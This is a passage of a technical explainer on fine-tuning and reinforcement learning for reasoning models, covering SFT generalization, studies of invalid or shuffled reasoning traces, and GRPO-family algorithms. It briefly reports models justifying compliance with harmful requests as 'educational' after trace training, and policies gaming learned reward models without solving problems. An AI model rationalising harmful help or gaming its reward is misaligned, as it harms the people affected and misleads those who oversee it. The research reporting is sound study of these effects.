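|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed prompt | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% |
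| SFT on traces, fixed prompt | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT on traces, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied prompts fix the renaming problem but don't help with harder puzzles, where the traces do help. These results are good evidence that SFT can generalize, but weaker evidence that it matches reinforcement learning. The traces came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so the student was copying a policy that reinforcement learning had produced. The reinforcement learning baseline was also poorly tuned in places. With Llama-3.1-8B, it solved only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles, but on card games with five cards instead of four, it scored 37%, compared with 23% for the best form of SFT.

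Ren and colleagues used more realistic data, 20,480 math problems with long traces from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch (one pass through the data), Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at math but only slightly better at other kinds of reasoning, and it was worse at following instructions. This matches the earlier pessimistic results. Over longer training, however, scores outside math often dipped and then recovered. After eight epochs, the model had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. Its responses grew very long during the dip and became shorter as it recovered.

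Repetition itself seems to help. With the number of updates and examples per update fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. The traces mattered too. When the team deleted them and kept only the final step-by-step solutions, the science score after eight epochs was 48.3%. Training on traces from a simple arithmetic game raised the AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%, a gain that is hard to attribute to memorized math problems.

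A model with 1.7 billion parameters, however, gained little or got worse, and sixteen epochs at a high, constant learning rate made even the 14-billion-parameter model worse at math. Training on traces also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In 67.3% of responses to such requests, the model produced a justification for helping, such as that the answer was educational, compared with 31.0% when the training data had no long traces and 6.3% before fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite pattern over time, with performance on unfamiliar tasks rising and then falling. They suggest that the choice of tasks may explain the difference.

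The slogan therefore holds for SFT with short answers and a prompt that never varies, but not for SFT in general. The practical lesson from Sokoban is that anything that stays constant in the training prompts may stop influencing the model.

### A starting point for reinforcement learning

Most developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning, which needs a model that sometimes succeeds. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT, every run failed because the base model rambled and the verifier could not extract an answer to score. They also found that reinforcement learning could not fix a model that had received far too much SFT on one rule.

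The order of the stages also matters, because SFT does harm when it follows reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues found that SFT changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and that much of the change is redundant. Undoing a random half of SFT's changes lowered average accuracy from 29.3% to 28.4%, while undoing a random half of reinforcement learning's changes lowered it from 35.5% to 29.9%. They suspect that SFT does harm when it comes second because its large changes overwrite the small ones that reinforcement learning depends on.

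Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models and found many cases where the model with the best score after SFT did not do best after reinforcement learning. In one set of runs with Llama-3-8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Mistral-NeMo-12B's SFT score kept improving through four epochs of SFT, but its score after reinforcement learning levelled off after two epochs of SFT. Training on the shortest traces raised SFT scores fastest but led to worse final results than training on a random mix.

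A likely reason is that the model's solutions become less varied. GRPO, the algorithm in most of these studies, compares several attempts at the same problem, so it gets no training signal if they all succeed or all fail. Extra SFT can raise the score by making the model produce its most common solution more consistently, which leaves fewer alternatives to explore during reinforcement learning. Token weights can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues got their best SFT score for Qwen3-1.7B-Base by training only on tokens that the model already considered likely, but that model scored lowest after reinforcement learning. *PriFT* (2026) reports a milder effect for DFT, which produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT but one that gained less from reinforcement learning.

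Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is the loss on reasoning examples held out of training, which rises when the model overfits. The other is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, measured at a large k. Zhang and colleagues are less convinced by pass@k because it too sometimes ranked their models incorrectly.

Yu and colleagues cite two studies in which early checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through SFT) gave reinforcement learning a better start than later ones. Ren and colleagues needed eight epochs, but they were evaluating the model after SFT alone. Stopping very early can also hurt. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two epochs on half the data beat one epoch on all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning.

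Since 2025, many researchers have mixed SFT with reinforcement learning instead of doing one after the other, for example by adding a teacher's traces to the model's own attempts. They reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues traced much of that advantage to two bugs in the software used for the SFT baselines.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, the software splits each batch into pieces and adds up the weight changes computed from each piece. In one common configuration, only the first piece's changes reached the optimizer, the component that applies them. The other bug was that the program averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, so if one piece held 1,000 response tokens and another 8,000, each token in the first counted eight times as much as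 a token in the second. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six benchmarks, from 48.3 to 54.0. The DeepSpeed fix alone raised it to 53.4.

When SFT was implemented correctly, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on math, compared with the 53.2 reported for the best method that mixed the two. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. The mixed methods ran on other software without the DeepSpeed bug, so the bug had lowered only the scores of the SFT-then-RL baselines. One baseline was weak for a different reason, a learning rate ten times lower than the others used.

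Mixed training may still help. The best mixed method still led by 2.6 points on questions outside math, and none of these papers tried mixing after a properly trained SFT stage. The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024 and also affected other popular training packages, so SFT results in unrelated papers may be too low as well.

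## How much the content of the training traces matters

A training trace contains intermediate results, has a recognisable layout, and gives the model thousands of extra tokens in which to compute. Any of these might explain why fine-tuning on traces raises accuracy. To separate their effects, researchers have damaged traces in known ways, trained models on them and compared the models' answers.

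These experiments depend on distinguishing three properties: whether the answer is correct, whether the trace is valid (its steps correctly derive the answer), and whether the trace helps (the model solves more problems with it than without it). A trace whose errors cancel out is invalid even though its answer is correct. A model that could have added 3 and 6 immediately may write a valid derivation that doesn't help it. Faithfulness, or whether the trace reflects what led the model to its answer, is a separate property covered in a later section.

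### A word problem that a program can check

Nobody can mechanically check the validity of R1's traces because they run to pages of ordinary English. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses iGSM, a generator of artificial school math problems that Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025. iGSM records which quantities each result depends on, so a program can check every step of a trace against the problem.

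In one iGSM problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

| Name | Quantity | Calculation |
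|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 39, which leaves 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A × m = 336, which leaves 14 |

The walruses are a distraction, and the problem never mentions the total in the fourth row. The checker reads the trace and applies four tests:

1. Every name has a definition before its first use. Computing m before Q would fail.
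2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that it depends on. Writing m = A + w would fail, even though A and Q are both 21.
3. The arithmetic is right. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail.
4. The trace ends with the quantity in the question. Stopping at m would fail.

A trace counts as valid if it passes all four checks. The checker's one gap is that it doesn't test which operation joins two quantities, so a trace that multiplied Q by w instead of adding them would pass, with a final answer of 3.

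Puduppully and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 51 million problems, each needing at most 15 operations (the manatee problem needs five). They then tested the models on problems needing up to 23, using 4,096 problems at each level.

### Correct answers after invalid steps

The model trained only on valid traces solved nearly every problem of a familiar length, but 58.0% of problems with 23 operations. The share of its correct answers that followed an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Training for twice as long made little difference.

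Of the 750 invalid traces that led to correct answers at 23 operations, 352 could not be parsed, for example because they used a symbol the model had never defined. None contained an arithmetic error. Just over half failed only when the checker compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. In most of these cases, the wrong quantity, or the result of using it, happened to have the right value, so the answer was still correct. In 119 cases, a later multiplication by zero removed the error.

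The benchmark makes it easy for an invalid trace to end in a correct answer. There are only 23 possible values, so coincidences are common, and zero is the correct answer to about 15% of the problems. In ordinary arithmetic, mistakes would probably leave the answer correct less often. Even on the hardest problems, 94% of valid traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. A correct answer to an unfamiliar problem is therefore weak evidence of a valid derivation, but the two are still closely related.

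### Swapped and shuffled traces

Next, the team trained the same kind of model on damaged traces. For the swapped set, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem, followed by the original problem's correct answer. For the shuffled sets, they shuffled the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or more of the sentences in each trace and left the rest intact. They never shuffled only part of a sentence, so the 10% set had 21% of its tokens out of order. The table gives the share of correct answers.

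| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

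A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the swapped model had almost no ability left beyond the lengths it was trained on. Within those lengths it seemed to do well, but its traces could be what Puduppully and colleagues call "pure ritual". When asked for the number of bones in a shark, it wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, all equal to zero, and then gave the correct answer, 11.

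The model trained without any traces, in the last row of the table, scored 87.6%, so the swapped traces did not help. Nearly half of the test problems in the first column need four operations or fewer, and both models solved almost all of those without a usable trace. The 81.7% reflects how many problems are short enough to solve that way.

The 10% shuffled model did as well as the clean one. Its two-point lead at 23 operations is within the variation between runs, since two runs of the clean recipe differed by ten points there. None of its traces passed the checker, but the checker rejects any trace with an unreadable opening. The scrambled opening still contains names and values, and the model can probably compute the early steps in it without writing them out. The remaining steps are in order. The 30% shuffled model is better evidence that a trace can help without being valid. At 15 operations,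 it solved 74.9% of the problems without ever writing a valid trace, while the model without traces solved 24.7%. The benefit disappeared with more shuffling, and fully shuffled traces were worse than none.

Some properties that look like reasoning also turned out to come from the training data. Ye and colleagues observed that iGSM models compute only the quantities a question needs and took this as a sign of planning, but the models' training traces also included only those quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the traces it generated on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on traces without such steps. They also gave this second model familiar problem texts with a different question at the end. It computed unneeded quantities more often, though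 still in fewer than 10% of its correct solutions, and nearly all of those quantities were steps towards answering the original question.

### Mazes, where swapped traces did help

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, had already tried swapping traces for mazes, with a very different result. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid with walls. The training traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that gives each cell n the score

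f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is the distance from n to the goal if there were no walls. A* keeps a list of open cells. It repeatedly closes the one with the lowest score and adds that cell's neighbours to the list. The trace records each of these operations, so a program can replay it and find any illegal one.

The team trained models on 500,000 mazes made either by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, or by a generator that scatters walls at random. The table shows how many test mazes the models solved. The test mazes included caves that a third program carved by a random walk.

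| Training mazes | Training traces | Same kind of maze | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

In this study, training on traces from the wrong maze worked far better than training on no traces, and at least as well as training on the right ones. In a smaller experiment, the team swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered as it approached 100%. The team concluded that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

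They then trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The accuracy of the model trained on scattered walls and correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed at 97% to 98%. Its counterpart trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy and still never wrote a valid trace. The drop to 43.4% somewhat overstates the loss of validity. Among all traces on all five kinds of test maze, the valid share fell from 39.7% to 32.8%, so much of the larger drop came from newly solved mazes with invalid traces. Still, accuracy rose without a matching rise in validity. A later section covers training that rewards valid steps.

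It is not obvious why mazes and word problems gave such different results. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar maze only changes the layout of the same grid, while a harder iGSM problem needs a longer chain of dependent operations. That could explain why swapped traces worked on unfamiliar mazes, but not why they raised accuracy from 10% to 83% on familiar ones. The model may have used the extra tokens for computation unrelated to their content. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can learn to use meaningless filler tokens this way on a task whose parts can be computed in parallel.

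Another possibility is that the answer-only model was unusually weak. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had been through ordinary pre-training, on 50,000 mazes without loops. It solved 99.7% of such mazes after training on solutions alone and 98.0% after training on swapped traces. On mazes with long corridors, it scored 78.2% with solutions alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. The team considers these results largely consistent with those of the small models, but they look closer to the iGSM results, because swapped traces were no better than none and correct traces helped on a harder kind of maze. On caves, however, training on solutions alone worked best. The team suspects that Qwen had already seen maze problems in pre-training.

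### Structure and content in pretrained models

Most fine-tuning starts from a model that can already do arithmetic, and such models can improve despite a surprising amount of wrong content in their training traces. A survey by Yu and colleagues describes a 2025 study by Dacheng Li and colleagues in which disrupting the traces' structure, such as the order of the steps, hurt the student more than corrupting their content. The student improved substantially over its base model even when most of the mathematical operations in its training traces were wrong. Another study in the survey obtained large gains from just ten examples with corrupted content.

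A plausible explanation is that the student had already learned to add from the vast amount of text in pre-training, and a small set of traces with wrong sums did little to undo that. The traces taught it to work in steps, check its work and go back, and scrambling the order of the steps removes that pattern from the training data. If so, these results provide little evidence about how a model uses the content of its own traces when it solves a problem.

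Bhambri and colleagues (2026) found a similar tolerance in question answering. They broke questions into parts that a program could check and fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on correct or incorrect traces, each followed by the correct answer. The models trained on incorrect traces did better. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems.

Other experiments kept the length of the trace fixed and changed its content. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, took a million math traces, split them at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and had a larger model add a short summary after each piece. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these traces averaged 73.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 71.0 for the original traces. When the team replaced every token of the summaries with a mask symbol, the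 average was 72.2, so roughly half of the gain did not depend on the content of the summaries. The remaining advantage of 1.4 points is small, and two problems on the 2024 AIME account for two thirds of it.

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied models in use rather than in training. They sampled many traces per problem from each of 25 models and paired shorter and longer traces that followed the same plan. For most reasoning models, the extra length made almost no difference to accuracy. Where longer traces did help, the extra text tended to contain checks, and elaboration alone never distinguished successes from failures. They also tested six models by padding a short trace with fluent but irrelevant text. This left accuracy close to that of the short trace, while real reasoning of similar length scored 2 to 25 points higher.

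Two more results from 2026 support the view that the content of traces matters. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* reports that longer training traces helped a small Qwen model and attributes the benefit to their richer explanations. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, replacing the answer named in a Qwen3 model's trace with a wrong one made 40% to 58% of its correct answers on one set of questions wrong, even though the model could still see the evidence.

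### Whether to call traces thoughts

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking, and prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". They accept that traces improve accuracy, but object to assuming that a trace means the same thing to the model as it does to a human reader. They allow that some traces may be interpretable, but consider this accidental and no reason to trust an answer. Kambhampati also co-wrote the iGSM, maze and question-answering studies, so much of the evidence for this position comes from one group.

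Kambhampati and colleagues criticize the habit of reading a long trace as a sign of effort. A model trained on mazes solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. They also question the "aha" that DeepSeek highlighted in R1's traces, arguing that nothing inside the model changes at that moment except that the text is one token longer. But the probability of writing "aha" depends on all the preceding text, so the word can still mark a real turning point in the solution.

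Their practical worry is that traces lead people to trust answers they shouldn't. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues (2026), seeing a trace or its summary made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. This is a good reason to check answers independently, even if the model does use the trace to compute its answer.

As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest seeing a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write. For a task T, a useful addition A is any text for which

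P(correct | T + A) > P(correct | T)

This definition allows A to be text that makes no sense to a person, but A can also be meaningful, such as a correct intermediate result. The stronger claim that content is irrelevant does not fit the collapse of the swapped iGSM model on long problems. Puduppully and colleagues do not make that claim. They write that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even if its trace is invalid.

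### From small models to large ones

The iGSM model, a small model trained from scratch, wrote invalid derivations of correct answers even though its training traces were all valid, its task had a fixed format and it had no incentive to hide anything. This shows that invalid traces are possible under these conditions, so none of the conditions can guarantee valid traces in a larger model.

The experiments can't show how often larger models do this. The 31.6% figure depends on the use of arithmetic modulo 23 and on how far the test problems exceeded the training lengths. Larger models can probably also solve longer problems without a trace. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers instead of 12, so it can do more sequential steps before it writes anything, and a problem with 15 operations may be as easy for it as one with four is for the small model. Pretrained models also have knowledge that lets them ignore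 bad training traces, which a model trained from scratch lacks.

In at least one larger model, Qwen3-8B, traces are also valid less often on unfamiliar problems. The model was trained on correct A* traces for mazes without loops. On new mazes of that kind, every correct path it found came after a valid trace. It solved 53.4% of cave mazes, but only 33.7% of those solutions came after a valid trace.

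## Reinforcement learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning can train a model without example traces, because the model learns from its own attempts, which a verifier scores. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert helped coin. A problem can be verifiable without having a single known answer. For example, many programs can pass the same tests for a coding problem.

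### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 32 problems and went as follows:

1. Sample 16 rollouts for each problem.
2. Run the verifier on every rollout to get its reward.
3. Compare each reward with the average for the same problem. The difference, after rescaling, is the rollout's advantage.
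4. Change the weights so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable.
5. Move on to new problems.

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 such steps, or 1.6 passes over its problems. Lambert notes that some projects make hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set of problems, compared with one or two passes in ordinary SFT.

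### The policy gradient

Step 4 follows from a short derivation. Let R(y) be the reward for response y. The quantity to make large is the expected reward,

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y)

where the sum runs over every possible response. The reward of a given response is a fixed number, so changing the weights θ changes only the probabilities:

∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y | x)

No computer can go through every possible response, but it can sample some. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the sum is also an average over sampled responses:

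∇J = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y | x) ] = E[ R(y) Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

The last factor in the policy gradient is the gradient that SFT uses for a token. The policy gradient is therefore SFT on the model's own rollouts, with each rollout weighted by its reward. The verifier only supplies the reward, so it can be any program that returns a number.

With rewards of 1 and 0, failed rollouts drop out of the formula, as they do in STaR. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward lets failures count too. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1:

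E[ b ∇log π(y | x) ] = b Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

A good baseline reduces noise. If a model solves a problem nine times out of ten, a baseline of 0.9 gives each success a weight of 0.1 and each failure a weight of −0.9. Without the baseline, each success would have a weight of 1, and training would strongly reinforce whatever that response happened to contain.

GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so each rollout's baseline depends partly on its own reward, which strictly it shouldn't. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that subtracting this average gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts.

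### Advantages in a group of eight

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the sum of the primes below 20, and two of them reach the correct answer, 77. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other groups of eight.

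| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure within a group strongly affects the update. If the answers in a group are all correct or all incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This often happens with very easy or very hard problems, and it wastes the computation spent on those rollouts.

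Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so false steps in correct rollouts also become more probable, as in STaR. Training can separate good steps from bad ones only by comparing many rollouts, since a harmful step should appear more often in rollouts that fail.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

Sampling long traces is slow, so developers usually make several updates from one batch. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for 16 updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio

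rᵢₜ = π(yᵢₜ | x, yᵢ₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁; θ) / π(yᵢₜ | x, yᵢ₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁; θ_old)

If the current policy is 1.1 times as likely to write a token as the old policy was, the token counts 1.1 times as much. This correction is called importance sampling. The full objective, which training makes as large as possible, is

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β Dᵢₜ }

where G is the number of rollouts in the group and |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.

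Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30, and ε is the usual 0.2. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective rises with its probability up to 0.36 and is flat beyond that, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.24. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit applies only in the direction the advantage favors. If updates driven by other tokens have lowered the probability of a token with positive advantage to 0.10, the gradient can still raise it.

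Developers disagree about how tight the limit should be. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which removes the lower limit on the ratio and sets the upper limit at 11. It found that low values of ε cut off the gradients of too many tokens, while high values could make training unstable.

The optional last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, an earlier copy of the model:

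D = π_ref / π − log(π_ref / π) − 1

This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The estimate is zero when both policies give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. The penalty comes from training on human preferences, where a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A program that checks answers doesn't have this limit, so Liu and colleagues set β to zero. DeepSeek kept a small penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

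### How GRPO differs from PPO

GRPO's clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. Instead of using groups, PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished rollout. A token's advantage then depends on how the outcome compares with these predictions, so tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages.

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the value model's task is especially hard for reasoning models, because the policy may reverse a conclusion later in the same trace. PPO also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, and these penalties add up over a long response, which may discourage long traces. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the loss instead.

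DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on school competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with default settings, but nearly caught up when DeepSeek raised the parameter λ from 0.95 to 1. This parameter controls how far back the final reward reaches. At 0.95, the reward reaches a token 100 positions before the end with a direct weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so training on early tokens depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions. At 1, the reward reaches every token in full. GRPO's main advantage over a well-tuned PPO is therefore that it takes less computation.

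### R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Its reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward from the verifier and a format reward for placing the trace between thinking tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the trace. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because a policy can learn to get high scores from such models without solving the problem.

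During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several samples raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although training did not reward length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and response length jumped. Over time, the traces included more checking and more alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Liu and colleagues found such phrases in the base model's responses too, so reinforcement learning made an existing habit more frequent.

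R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from the base model's training text, which is mostly in those two languages. The accuracy reward didn't discourage mixing, because it was the same whether a trace used one language or two. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of a trace's words in the target language. This made traces more readable but slightly lowered performance.

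The finished R1 was better overall, but R1-Zero scored higher on graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%). On a test of following precise instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, against 83.3% for R1. R1-Zero had been rewarded only for correct answers and one simple format, and it was weak at much of what those rewards didn't cover.

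### Long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth in length, which many researchers took as a sign of better reasoning, can come from the factor 1/|yᵢ| in the GRPO objective. Suppose two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 8,000. The advantage is weighted to −0.58 / 1,000 = −0.00058 for each token in the short rollout and about −0.00007 in the long one, an eighth as much. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same factor makes training reinforce short ones more strongly.

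Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the response length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. In the groups of eight above, it triples the difference from the mean when one rollout is correct, but only doubles it when four are.

Liu and colleagues compared the two objectives on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Responses grew longer with both at first, but after the reward levelled off, only GRPO's responses kept getting longer. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers. The team also found the same division by length in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO formula does not contain it.

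This bias may not explain why R1-Zero's traces grew longer, however. The objective given in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by response length. If DeepSeek's code matches that objective, the traces grew for some other reason, and the simplest explanation is that longer traces were more often correct.

### DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, fixes the same problem differently. It divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so each of them counts equally. It still divides by the standard deviation.

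| Objective | Divides the loss by | Divides advantages by the standard deviation | Push per token on the 8,000-token wrong answer, relative to the 1,000-token one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each rollout's own length | Yes | One eighth |
| DAPO | Total tokens in the group | Yes | Equal |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | No | Equal |

This is one of several changes the DAPO team made after first trying to reproduce R1-Zero. DeepSeek had reached 47% on the 2024 AIME by training Qwen2.5-32B the same way as R1-Zero, but the DAPO team's first GRPO run on that model reached only 30%. The team then added its changes one at a time.

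| Training method | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + Ignore rollouts cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| + Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + Penalise very long rollouts gradually | 41% |
| + Weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| + Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

A rollout that hits the length limit has no final answer, so the verifier marks it wrong even if its reasoning was sound. Ignoring such rollouts removes this noise. The gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so a rollout of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

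The team changed the clipping because, in its early runs, rollouts for the same problem became nearly identical. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. This holds back the rare tokens that start new approaches. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 lets the rarer token reach 0.0128, a tiny difference that compounds over many updates. The team kept the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push rare tokens down to zero.

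The final change, dynamic sampling, keeps drawing problems until every group in the batch has both right and wrong answers. As *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains, groups with identical rewards shrink the batch's gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. Dynamic sampling requires extra rollouts, but the DAPO team reached the same accuracy sooner with it.

The table suggests which changes helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of each one, because every gain depends on the changes already in place. An improvement of one or two points on a 30-problem exam is also weak evidence. To make answers easier to verify, the team also rewrote the training problems so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the rewritten problem would ask for a + b + c.

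### One ratio for the whole response

The verifier rewards whole responses, but GRPO corrects and clips individual tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this mismatch adds noise that builds up over long traces and can make training collapse. Their method, GSPO, gives every token in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

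sᵢ = ( π(yᵢ | x; θ) / π(yᵢ | x; θ_old) )^(1/|yᵢ|)

Averaging keeps sᵢ very close to 1, so GSPO needs much tighter clipping limits, 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. If one token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, sᵢ is 1.0007. This is above the upper limit, so if the response has a positive advantage, GSPO leaves all of it out of the update. In the team's experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster.

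GSPO's benefit may come from its clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test that kept the clipping but removed the weighting by sᵢ, and the learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped. *HISPO* (2026) points out that GSPO treats the whole trace as one unit, so it cannot adjust the correction for different parts of the trace.

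### Rewards for shorter traces

Developers also use length penalties to make models cheaper to run. A fixed limit treats easy and hard problems alike. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalises only the text after the first correct answer. If a correct 6,000-token response first reaches the answer at token 4,000, the remaining 2,000 tokens are a third of the response, so the penalty is a third of the reward for a correct answer. A response that starts with a wrong answer and later corrects it is not penalised for the correction.

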